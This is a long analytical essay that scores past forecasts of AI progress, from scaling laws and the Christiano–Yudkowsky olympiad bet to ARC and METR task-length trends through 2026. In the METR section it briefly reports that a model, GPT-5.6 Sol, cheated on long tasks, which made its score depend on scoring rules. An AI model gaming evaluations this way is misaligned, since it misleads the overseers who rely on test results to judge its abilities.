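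Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, 2024). A larger model may give the right answer a higher probability and still choose a wrong answer whose probability has risen even more.

The choice of metric seems to explain many of the jumps in performance, especially on tasks with several steps that must all be right, but the jumps still cause problems for forecasters. Someone who wants working software cares whether the whole program runs, and the share of programs that run can change quickly even when the token-by-token score changes slowly. A metric that changes smoothly helps only if the forecaster finds it before the jump and small models succeed at least occasionally.

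Some jumps may also be real. Gwern argued that a network trained on a few sums finds it easier to memorise them than to learn to add, but that with enough sums, learning to add becomes easier. A network that switches from memorising to adding has changed how it works, regardless of the metric used to measure its performance.

### Marcus and the wall

A year before GPT-4's release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the period's best-known forecast that progress would stall, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), in the magazine *Nautilus*. He argued that deep learning recognises patterns, so it works well on cases that resemble its training data and fails on unusual ones, which makes it dangerous where errors could do serious harm. As an example, he cited a story about somebody who adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice, which GPT-3 continued with "drink it. You are now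 dead."

The article contained many separate claims, and they fared very differently.

| Marcus's claim in March 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Deep learning may already be near its scaling limits | GPT-4's loss followed the predicted curve a year later |
| Scale is starting to falter on reasoning and common sense | GPT-4 scored 95.3% on a test of common sense about everyday events, against 85.5% for GPT-3.5; scores on competition mathematics rose about tenfold |
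| Larger models are more fluent but no more trustworthy | GPT-4 still made up facts; OpenAI credited further training after pretraining with improving its accuracy |
| Scaling laws are observations that may not last | True, though this one lasted through GPT-4 |
| Predicting words is not the same as comprehension | No agreed test |
| Deep learning struggles with arithmetic | GPT-4 scored 92% on school mathematics problems, although OpenAI had trained it on some similar ones |
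| A symbolic program beat deep learning at the game NetHack | True in 2021, but not a forecast |
| Nobody has replaced a radiologist | True in 2022, but not a forecast |
| Money spent on scaling driverless cars may be wasted | Conditional on scale failing, so not scored |
| Combining deep learning with symbols is the best way forward | Depends on what counts as a combination |

Marcus was right to call the scaling law an observation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats such laws as local descriptions, because different conditions give different slopes. But someone could accept this in 2022 and still expect the curve to continue for several more years. The evidence that scaling was faltering came mainly from Gopher and similar models, which DeepMind soon found had been trained on too little text. Marcus treated a problem with how developers were scaling as a possible limit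 of scaling itself.

Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the article was about why scale would not lead to AGI. The article does argue this, and the question is still open. But it also suggested in early 2022 that limits were close, and a company that had planned on that basis would have been badly unprepared for 2023. Reports in 2024 that pretraining gains were slowing revived talk of a wall, but a slowdown two years later doesn't make the article's timing right.

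Marcus's forecast about hybrids is harder to judge. OpenAI described GPT-4 as a network pretrained to predict tokens and then adjusted using human feedback, and mentioned no symbolic component. Soon afterwards, researchers let GPT-4 write and run Python programs, which manipulate symbols in exactly Marcus's sense, and it scored 84.3% on competition mathematics. The best score without such tools was 69.6%. If a language model with a programming tool counts as a hybrid, Marcus can claim some credit. But his article suggests a deeper combination, since he wanted researchers to stop relying on deep learning as the core of AI.

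Other sceptics were more specific. In *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, the blogger Nostalgebraist predicted in 2021 that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but "little will come of it". The forecast failed quickly, because models were soon getting most of a set of difficult mathematics problems right, which they could not have done just by imitating the sound of reasoning.

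### Forecasting two tests

Those problems came from MATH, a set of American high-school competition questions published in early 2021. The best model solved about 7%, while computer science students solved 40% to 90%. Planned Obsolescence, a blog Ajeya Cotra writes for, quotes the test's creators as warning that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size. If this continued, they wrote, substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale.

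That August, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose group had helped create the test, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best scores on four tests as of 30 June in each of the next four years. MMLU, the other language test, has multiple-choice questions from 57 school and professional subjects. The remaining two tested vision, one using images altered to fool the network.

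| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |

Both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Steinhardt had found even their forecasts surprisingly bold, and he thought most of his colleagues expected less progress than he did. Low prizes and an awkward interface may have hurt the contest a little, but they can't explain why the forecasts were so far off. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for forecasts from Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, who gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed 50% even in 2026.

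The size of the error on MATH depends on the chance timing of one result. Google released the 50.3% score, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. If Google had released it a day later, the forecast would have been about six points too high instead of 38 points too low. The contest's forecasts for later years give a fairer measure. Participants expected 21% in 2023 and 52% in 2025, so the score passed 50% three years earlier than they predicted.

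The forecasts had extended a low score and a slow trend on MATH, a new test that few people had tried to solve. Minerva combined a large language model with extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. It wrote out its reasoning step by step and answered each question many times, and its builders took the most common answer. The MATH paper was therefore right that scale alone would not be enough, but the additional techniques were fairly simple and arrived within 18 months. There was also a precedent for a rapid rise on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, where the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

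Forecasters did better the next year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own probability distributions for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result of 69.6% fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result of 86.4% at his 66th, so neither surprised him much. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's participants again guessed too low on MMLU.

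Steinhardt could also check his reasoning, because he had written down the improvements he considered plausible. These were better methods for combining answers, more mathematical training text, better step-by-step prompts and larger models. He later estimated that about 11 points of the gain on MATH came from GPT-4 being larger and better trained than Minerva, and about 8 from training GPT-4 on its own correct step-by-step solutions. He had forgotten that larger models would also train on more text, and underestimated the effect of scale. Still, his forecast was good because he listed several improvements and allowed for some of them to fail.

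"Superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records in other fields, were slower to adjust. In a 2022 tournament, they first gave only a 5% chance that the best score on the MATH benchmark in 2024 would be above 55%. AI specialists in the same tournament came closer. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost $100 million to $180 million, whereas Cotra expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025.

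### The Metaculus tournament

Open Philanthropy had commissioned a broader set of forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. They covered test scores, computing hardware, numbers of research papers and economic indicators such as the value of technology companies.

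Prieto found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but only because forecasters' errors cancelled out. They underestimated test scores and overestimated hardware progress and the number of papers. Some of the overestimates are weak evidence about AI progress. One set of questions was about a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines.

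The forecasts were barely better than chance. Metaculus used a version of the logarithmic score in which higher is better and a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely gets zero. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions with numerical answers, and about 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. Longer-term forecasts were no worse than short-term ones, and forecasts on questions with more forecasters were no better. Prieto found no single cause for the biggest misses, so doubts about scaling probably do not explain all of them.

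### Scores

The broad and fine counts agree so far. For test scores, the error is the forecast minus the result.

| Forecast and date | Kind | Outcome | Error | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020: the loss keeps falling predictably with scale | Resource | It did through GPT-4 | Right | None given: a fitted pattern |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020: put most extra computing power into larger models | Method | Equal growth in text worked better | Wrong | Wrong: text mattered more |
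| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020: the law fails by about 10,000 petaflop-days | Stall | Developers changed how they scaled | Not cleanly tested | Partly right: text was the bottleneck |
| Gwern, 2020: larger models will keep gaining abilities | Method | They did through GPT-4 | Right, no date given | Right |
| Scaling hypothesis, as Gwern put it in 2020: scale is enough for AGI | Method | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
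| Gwern, 2020: an arms race is unlikely | Adoption | Rivals prioritised scale by 2022 | Wrong | Wrong: rivals changed their minds |
| OpenAI, before GPT-4 finished training: its final loss | Resource | Very close | Right | None given: a fitted pattern |
| OpenAI, before GPT-4 finished training: its coding scores | Resource | Close, except on the easiest problems | Mostly right | None given: a fitted pattern |
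| Creators of MATH, 2021: scale alone won't bring much progress | Stall | Scale plus simple techniques did | Partly right | Right |
| Nostalgebraist, 2021: larger models won't be smarter in new ways | Stall | Large gains in mathematics and exams by 2023 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Marcus, 2022: scaling limits may be close | Stall | Gains continued through GPT-4 | Wrong, though he hedged | Partly right: reliability lagged |
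| Marcus, 2022: scale alone won't produce AGI | Stall | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Marcus, 2022: hybrids are the way forward | Successor | GPT-4 had no known symbolic part, but programming tools helped it | Partly right if tools count; otherwise not met by 2023 | Partly right |
| Hypermind, 2021: 12.7% on MATH in June 2022 | Trend | 50.3% | −37.6 points | None given |
| Hypermind, 2021: 52% on MATH in June 2025 | Trend | Passed 50% in June 2022 | About +3 years | None given |
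| Hypermind, 2021: 57.1% on MMLU in June 2022 | Trend | 67.5% | −10.4 points | None given |
| Hypermind, 2021: 70.4% on altered images in June 2022 | Trend | 66.6% | +3.8 points | None given |
| Hypermind, 2021: 73.0% on videos in June 2022 | Trend | 75.3% | −2.3 points | None given |
| Steinhardt, 2022: MATH and MMLU in June 2023 | Trend and method | 69.6% and 86.4% | Results at his 41st and 66th percentiles | Mostly right: he missed the growth in training text |
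| Metaculus tournament, commissioned in 2019: 69 resolved questions | Mixed | Test scores higher than forecast; hardware and papers lower | Average score 0.70, where chance is 0 | None given |

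## The mathematics olympiad bet and reasoning models

The contest forecasts for MATH extended a slow trend. In the 2021 debate that also covered AlphaGo, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how far to trust such trends. Christiano thought people could use measurements to anticipate what was coming, while Yudkowsky thought the important steps would be much harder to foresee. One of the few questions they disagreed on enough to bet was about a mathematics competition for school students.

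### Smooth or jerky progress

Christiano argued that giant jumps are rare when many people work on a problem and improve steadily, and that many people will work on a problem when its solution is worth a lot of money. He concluded that very powerful AI should follow slightly weaker AI that is already valuable. As a test, he suggested that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled within a single year.

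In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their debate, Yudkowsky replied that a forerunner with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect. He gave the example of the Wright brothers, who built prototypes, but not ones that flew at a fifth of the speed. He also thought important inventions often begin as odd prototypes outside the crowded areas that get most of the money.

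An early test favored Christiano. Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2021) discussed EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from unusually little play. Yudkowsky at first thought it refuted Christiano's view. But one estimate put the gain at about fourfold, and Christiano guessed the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold. DeepMind then published similar results. Yudkowsky conceded a "Bayes point", or credit for the better prediction. He added that even jerky progress looks smooth in most weeks, so Christiano would often win small amounts, while Yudkowsky would win back more every year or two.

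### The odds

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), top school students get nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven points each. Christiano planned to forecast AI's results by drawing "straight-ish lines" through the scores of earlier theorem-proving programs, and he first guessed that gold was well over five years away. Yudkowsky suspected that theorem proving still needed a key technique, as Go had before AlphaGo, and that AI could win gold soon after somebody found it.

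Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at less than 4%. He raised it to 8% after looking at past papers and seeing that four solved problems are sometimes enough for gold. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded the final probabilities as under 8% for himself and over 16% for Yudkowsky. He also gave a chance of under 4% that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Problem 6 would usually count as the hardest, but problem 3 would replace it if problem 6 was of a type that suits machines.

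They scored the bet by comparing the probabilities they had given to what happened. Taking the odds as exactly 8% and 16%, gold would earn Yudkowsky

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit

and no gold would earn Christiano

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

or about an eighth of a bit. The payoffs are unequal because both men thought gold unlikely, so its absence would have told an observer little about who was the better forecaster. On average, Yudkowsky would come out ahead if the true chance was above about 11.6%.

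The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same milestone in its 2022 tournament, where superforecasters had been slow to adjust their forecasts on MATH. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, with a median date of 2035. The tournament's AI specialists gave it an 8.6% chance, with a median date of 2030.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
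|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 2.6 bits |
| Tournament's AI specialists | 8.6% | 0.84 | 3.5 bits |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 3.6 bits |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 5.4 bits |

All of them did much worse than a 50% forecast, which gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 1 bit. The superforecasters' error is the hardest to excuse because most of their tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, came after Minerva's jump on MATH. Christiano and Yudkowsky had settled their odds months earlier.

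### The 2025 olympiad

DeepMind came close in 2024. Its AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 systems solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver-medal score. *AI achieves silver medal standard* notes that the systems took up to three days on some problems. One of the four they solved was problem 6, which only five students solved. But under Christiano's rule, the hardest problem that year was problem 3, because it was combinatorics (roughly, counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra. The systems failed to solve problem 3, and the time limit would have ruled out their solution to problem 6 anyway.

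In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that its language model had solved the first five problems within the students' time limits and without tools. Both models scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold, and failed on problem 6, the hardest under Christiano's rule. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes the olympiad's president confirming Google's score, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that scores depend heavily on conditions such as how many attempts a team makes before choosing one, and said he would not comment on results whose methods had not been disclosed beforehand. Google had given its model some general hints and a collection of good solutions to earlier problems.

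Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's project, recalled forecasting in 2021 that the best MATH score in July 2025 would be 30%, and thinking everyone else was too optimistic. Recalled forecasts are not scored here, though people seldom invent forecasts that make them look bad.

Shortly before the results, the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45%. Christiano explained there that he would concede if a system built before the olympiad won gold under its time limits. A commenter on the original bet reports that the market later resolved yes and that Christiano had confirmed it, so Yudkowsky won the bit. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the outcome less than clear cut because problem 6 went unsolved, but solving that problem was the subject of a separate forecast. Christiano gave it a 4% chance, which earned him a Brier score of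 0.0016, and Yudkowsky gave no odds.

### What the gold medals revealed

*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues that the olympiad was, by bad luck, a poor test. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, that run from 5 to about 50. The models solved the five problems rated 5 to 25 and failed to solve the one rated 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The olympiad therefore had no problem in the difficulty range that would have revealed a new ability. On the first problem, where a student needs one visual insight, the models wrote paragraphs of algebra.

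Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, because each model submitted one solution per problem and made no logical errors in the five it solved. Getting all five right requires high reliability on each problem. A model that solves each problem 70% of the time gets all five right only 17% of the time, while one at 95% does so 77% of the time.

The easy 2025 exam also helps Christiano's case a little, since his view of what machines would find difficult held up better than the probability he gave. He had worried that a fairly conventional program might win gold in a year with a low threshold or convenient problems, and he thought language models were very unlikely to solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems. The exam had five manageable problems and one very hard combinatorics problem.

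### Speed or smoothness

The bet tested how fast AI would improve much more than how smoothly, as Christiano said in advance. He wrote that theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and that few people had invested in it, so a surprise there would be little evidence about fields where many people work. Still, if an AI won gold, he planned to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, though by less if the hardest problems remained unsolved.

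Yudkowsky complained about which disagreements became bets. In a 2022 comment on the terms, he stressed that he had already named several events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model. Bets on these events would have tested the dispute about smoothness better, but none could be settled quickly.

Before the 2025 result, Christiano wrote on Manifold that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He also thought he had overestimated the difficulty of problems in a field he knew well from competing in the olympiad. Both remarks are about the pace of progress. The systems went from silver in 2024 to gold in 2025 by solving one more problem, which doesn't look like a leap.

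According to figures in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the median predicted date for an AI to win gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. The largest shift, 14 years, came between 2021 and 2022, before any system had won even a bronze medal.

Some people later claimed that extrapolating a trend would have given the right answer. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* (2025) starts from a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that OpenAI's o3 model could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take people 20 minutes. The post assumes that this task length doubles every three months and allows nine months of progress, six of them for the gap between a laboratory's private and public models. That gives 160 minutes, well above the 90 that students have per problem. Even the usual doubling time of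 four months gives about 95. But without the six-month allowance the figure is 40 minutes at most, and the author chose the allowance after seeing the IMO result. A reader objected to this kind of adjustment, and this report does not score the claim.

### How reasoning models learn

Both gold-medal systems were reasoning models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a recipe for training such models in January 2025. A pretrained language model writes several long attempts at a problem with a known answer. A simple program checks each final answer and gives a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt then gets a grade

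A = (r − m) / s

where m is the average reward for that group of attempts and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive grade more likely and those in the others less likely.

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. Then the mean m is 0.25 and the standard deviation s is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight fail, the model has no difference to learn from. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, which pretraining provides.

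DeepSeek applied this to a pretrained model without first showing it worked examples of long reasoning. The model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, rose from 15.6% to 71%. The model also began to write longer attempts, check its work and try other approaches. OpenAI had reported a similar gain in September 2024 with o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which solved 74% of the AIME problems compared with 12% for OpenAI's ordinary model, GPT-4o. OpenAI went from that 12% to olympiad gold in 15 months.

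Proofs were harder to train on than numerical answers. Just before the 2025 olympiad, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) pointed out that reasoning models were trained largely on problems with short answers, and that language models struggled with proofs. OpenAI said that it had found general techniques for work that is hard to check. In the discussion under *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), one sceptical reader said the result was what you would expect from giving bigger models more of the same training. Another thought that a new and unexpected technique was plausible. Outsiders couldn't tell who was right because OpenAI did not publish its techniques.

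A system from Harmonic, a much smaller company, also solved the first five problems, writing its proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. Someone who correctly forecast the gold medal could easily have been wrong about the method.

### The wall of late 2024

Two months after o1 appeared, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large pretrained model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, one of the earliest believers in scale, had left OpenAI by then. He told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. At a conference in December he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. Kaplan and colleagues had also expected a shortage of text, but much sooner and for a different reason.

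OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It solved about 37% of the AIME problems, compared with 9% for GPT-4o in the same tests. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, solved 87%. More pretraining still helped, but in mathematics the new kind of training helped far more, and the resulting model cost much less to run.

The reports were therefore fairly accurate about pretraining but a poor guide to AI as a whole. Anyone who took them to mean that AI progress was stalling in general would have been surprised by the olympiad eight months later, although the reports also described reasoning models as the laboratories' way around the problem. Sutskever gave no date for his forecast, and pretraining is still the first stage of the leading systems in late 2026.

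### Chollet and the ARC test

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had predicted a different obstacle. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised patterns help little. Most people find the puzzles easy, but GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

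Chollet thought that language models mostly retrieve and apply learned patterns. He thought solving ARC would require a system that builds new solutions, probably by combining deep learning with a search through possible programs. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he doubted that a language model would score 80% on ARC within a year.

That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the contest's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained this version on some of the public ARC puzzles, and the o3 it released in April 2025 scored only about 53% at its medium setting. Strictly read, Chollet's doubt still held for models the public could use, but he called o3 a genuine breakthrough and wrote that people would have to update their intuitions about AI.

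Chollet also forecast that o3 might score below 30% on the next version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing power. He was right, as the version of o3 released in 2025 scored about 3%. But newer reasoning models passed 50% within a year of his forecast.

### A continuation or a replacement?

Chollet thought o3 worked differently from earlier language models. He guessed that it searched through possible chains of reasoning, much as AlphaGo searched through moves, which would make it close to the successor he had wanted. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and said o3 came from more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's recipe supports McAleese's account, because it produced a strong reasoning model without any separate search.

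Under a broad definition of the paradigm, reasoning models clearly continued it. They are neural networks of the same design as earlier language models, trained by the same method of adjusting weights, and they depend on pretraining. Two years before o1, Minerva was already writing out its steps and comparing many answers.

There is also a good case for calling this a new paradigm on the fine count. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whereas the new stage rewards it for being right, even if nobody has written the solution down. The new stage also gave developers a second way to use computing power. DeepSeek's scores before and after this stage are the best evidence that it mattered, because the pretrained model was the same in both. A forecaster who extrapolated the gains from pretraining alone would have expected much slower progress in mathematics.

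In 2021, Christiano thought AI was reasonably likely to look fairly different within 20 years, but that this was "kind of unlikely" within five (Christiano and colleagues). He expected any successor to start out worse than the established method and improve faster, so people would see it catching up. He made an exception for large private projects, whose progress can look sudden to outsiders because early results stay secret. o1 fits this exception fairly well. Published work on step-by-step reasoning had been improving for years, but the public saw the jump on the AIME all at once.

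Yudkowsky's guess that a technique was missing looks good if reinforcement learning on long reasoning counts as a new method, since it is a plausible candidate. He never said what the technique would be, though, and if methods are defined more broadly, the field won gold by developing the one it already had.

### Scores

The broad and fine counts agree unless the entry gives both. Brier scores take the stated limits, such as "under 8%", as exact.

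| Forecast and date | Kind | Outcome | Error | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2021–2022: under 8% for olympiad gold by 2025 | Trend, with few data | Gold in July 2025 | Brier score 0.85 | Partly right: hard combinatorics stayed out of reach, but progress was faster than he expected |
| Christiano, 2021–2022: under 4% for the hardest problem | Stall | Not solved under the bet's rules | Brier score 0.0016 | Right |
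| Yudkowsky, 2021: over 16% for gold by 2025 | Jump | Gold in July 2025 | Brier score 0.71 | Broad count: wrong, no new method; fine count: partly right |
| Christiano, 2021: AI unlikely to look fairly different within five years | Method | Still deep learning, with a new training stage | Right on the broad count; doubtful on the fine count | None given |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% for gold by 2025, median 2035 | Not stated | Gold in July 2025 | Brier score 0.95; +10 years | None given |
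| AI specialists, 2022: 8.6% for gold by 2025, median 2030 | Not stated | Gold in July 2025 | Brier score 0.84; +5 years | None given |
| Chollet, June 2024: language models unlikely to reach 80% on ARC within a year | Stall | o3 reached 87.5% in December 2024 | Broad count: wrong, unless only released models count; fine count: right about pretrained models | Partly right: more pretraining was not enough |
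| Chollet, before o3: ARC needs deep learning combined with program search | Successor | Reinforcement learning on long reasoning | Wrong on the broad count; partly right on the fine count | Partly right: models had to build new solutions, but needed no separate search |
| Chollet, December 2024: o3 may score below 30% on the next ARC test | Stall | About 3% for the released version | Right | Right |
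| Sutskever, December 2024: pretraining as we know it will end | Stall | Still the first stage of leading systems | Not met so far, no date given | Unresolved |

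## Trend forecasts and predictions of a successor to language models, 2025–2026

By January 2025 OpenAI's o1 and o3 had shown how much reinforcement learning could improve a language model. Many forecasters extrapolated the recent rise in test scores. Others, including two winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), thought language models were the wrong route to human-level intelligence and that a different kind of system would replace them. The two groups usually forecast different abilities of the same models, so their predictions seldom contradicted each other.

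### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey that asked them to forecast the year's AI results. Epoch AI later analysed their answers. Most had found the survey on X or in AI Digest's newsletter. About three-quarters reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, three decades sooner than the researchers in the 2016 survey had expected. If these long-range views had carried over to their forecasts for 2025, those forecasts would have been too high.

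| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real faults in Python programs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
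| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

On the four tests with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average. Forecasts in the 2021 Hypermind contest had missed by 13.5 points on the first four questions, mostly because of the MATH benchmark, so the improvement was modest. The RE-Bench result may also be too low, because it comes from one model that attempted only five of the seven problems.

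Few respondents explained their answers. On Cybench, some said the test looked hard but didn't extrapolate from its past scores, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected companies to train their models hard for a famous test and scores to climb quickly towards 90%. Epoch AI found these arguments sensible and was puzzled that the result was lower.

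The revenue forecast was the worst. The survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and a December figure would have brought the total to about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would give at most $19.2 billion even from the December figure. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold. Respondents had less good data on revenue than on test scores. Underestimating growth from a test score of 72% can also produce an error of at most 28 points, because the score can't pass 100%, while revenue has no such limit.

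The forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' risks. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose, so the medians had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher test scores than the others but were no more accurate.

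### The length of tasks that models complete

METR, the organisation that tests AI systems, has measured the trend that forecasters now use most. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff time skilled people on software tasks, let a model try the same tasks, and fit a curve to its successes. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is roughly

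p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the model's "50% time horizon". If b is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster than people.

In March 2025 METR reported that AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR calculated that if this trend continued and carried over to real work, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. He had thought there were decent arguments for a much bigger jump, to about eight hours by August 2025, because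 companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, but GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes.

| Model | Measured | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours, after a correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 to over 270 hours |
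| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

Extending GPT-5's result by 15 months gives about 10 hours at the historical rate and 24 hours at the 2025 rate, but the best models reached about 40 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months. Anyone who extended the trend in 2025 would therefore have correctly predicted growth but underestimated its speed.

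The later figures are much less certain than the earlier ones. METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, and according to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR got the low end of the range for GPT-5.6 Sol by counting the model's cheating as failure and the high end by counting it as success.

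Together, two reanalyses suggest that METR's time horizon trend may have a stable slope without representing steady progress. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human task times and found that individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. A model's horizon could therefore grow from three minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours.

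A similar forecast for models answering without written reasoning was also too slow. Using data up to April 2026, the makers of a test called Think Fast expected models to manage seven-minute tasks by 2028 and 30-minute tasks by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model can probably already manage tasks of 15 to 40 minutes.

### Tasks that nobody can grade automatically

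METR's original tasks have answers that a program can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues examined whether progress extended beyond them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers asked models to design new AI tests for METR. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the best design came from Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which Faisal says METR rated "borderline above the bar", when a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

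*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. It found that, at 80% reliability, extrapolations from METR's chart gave task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

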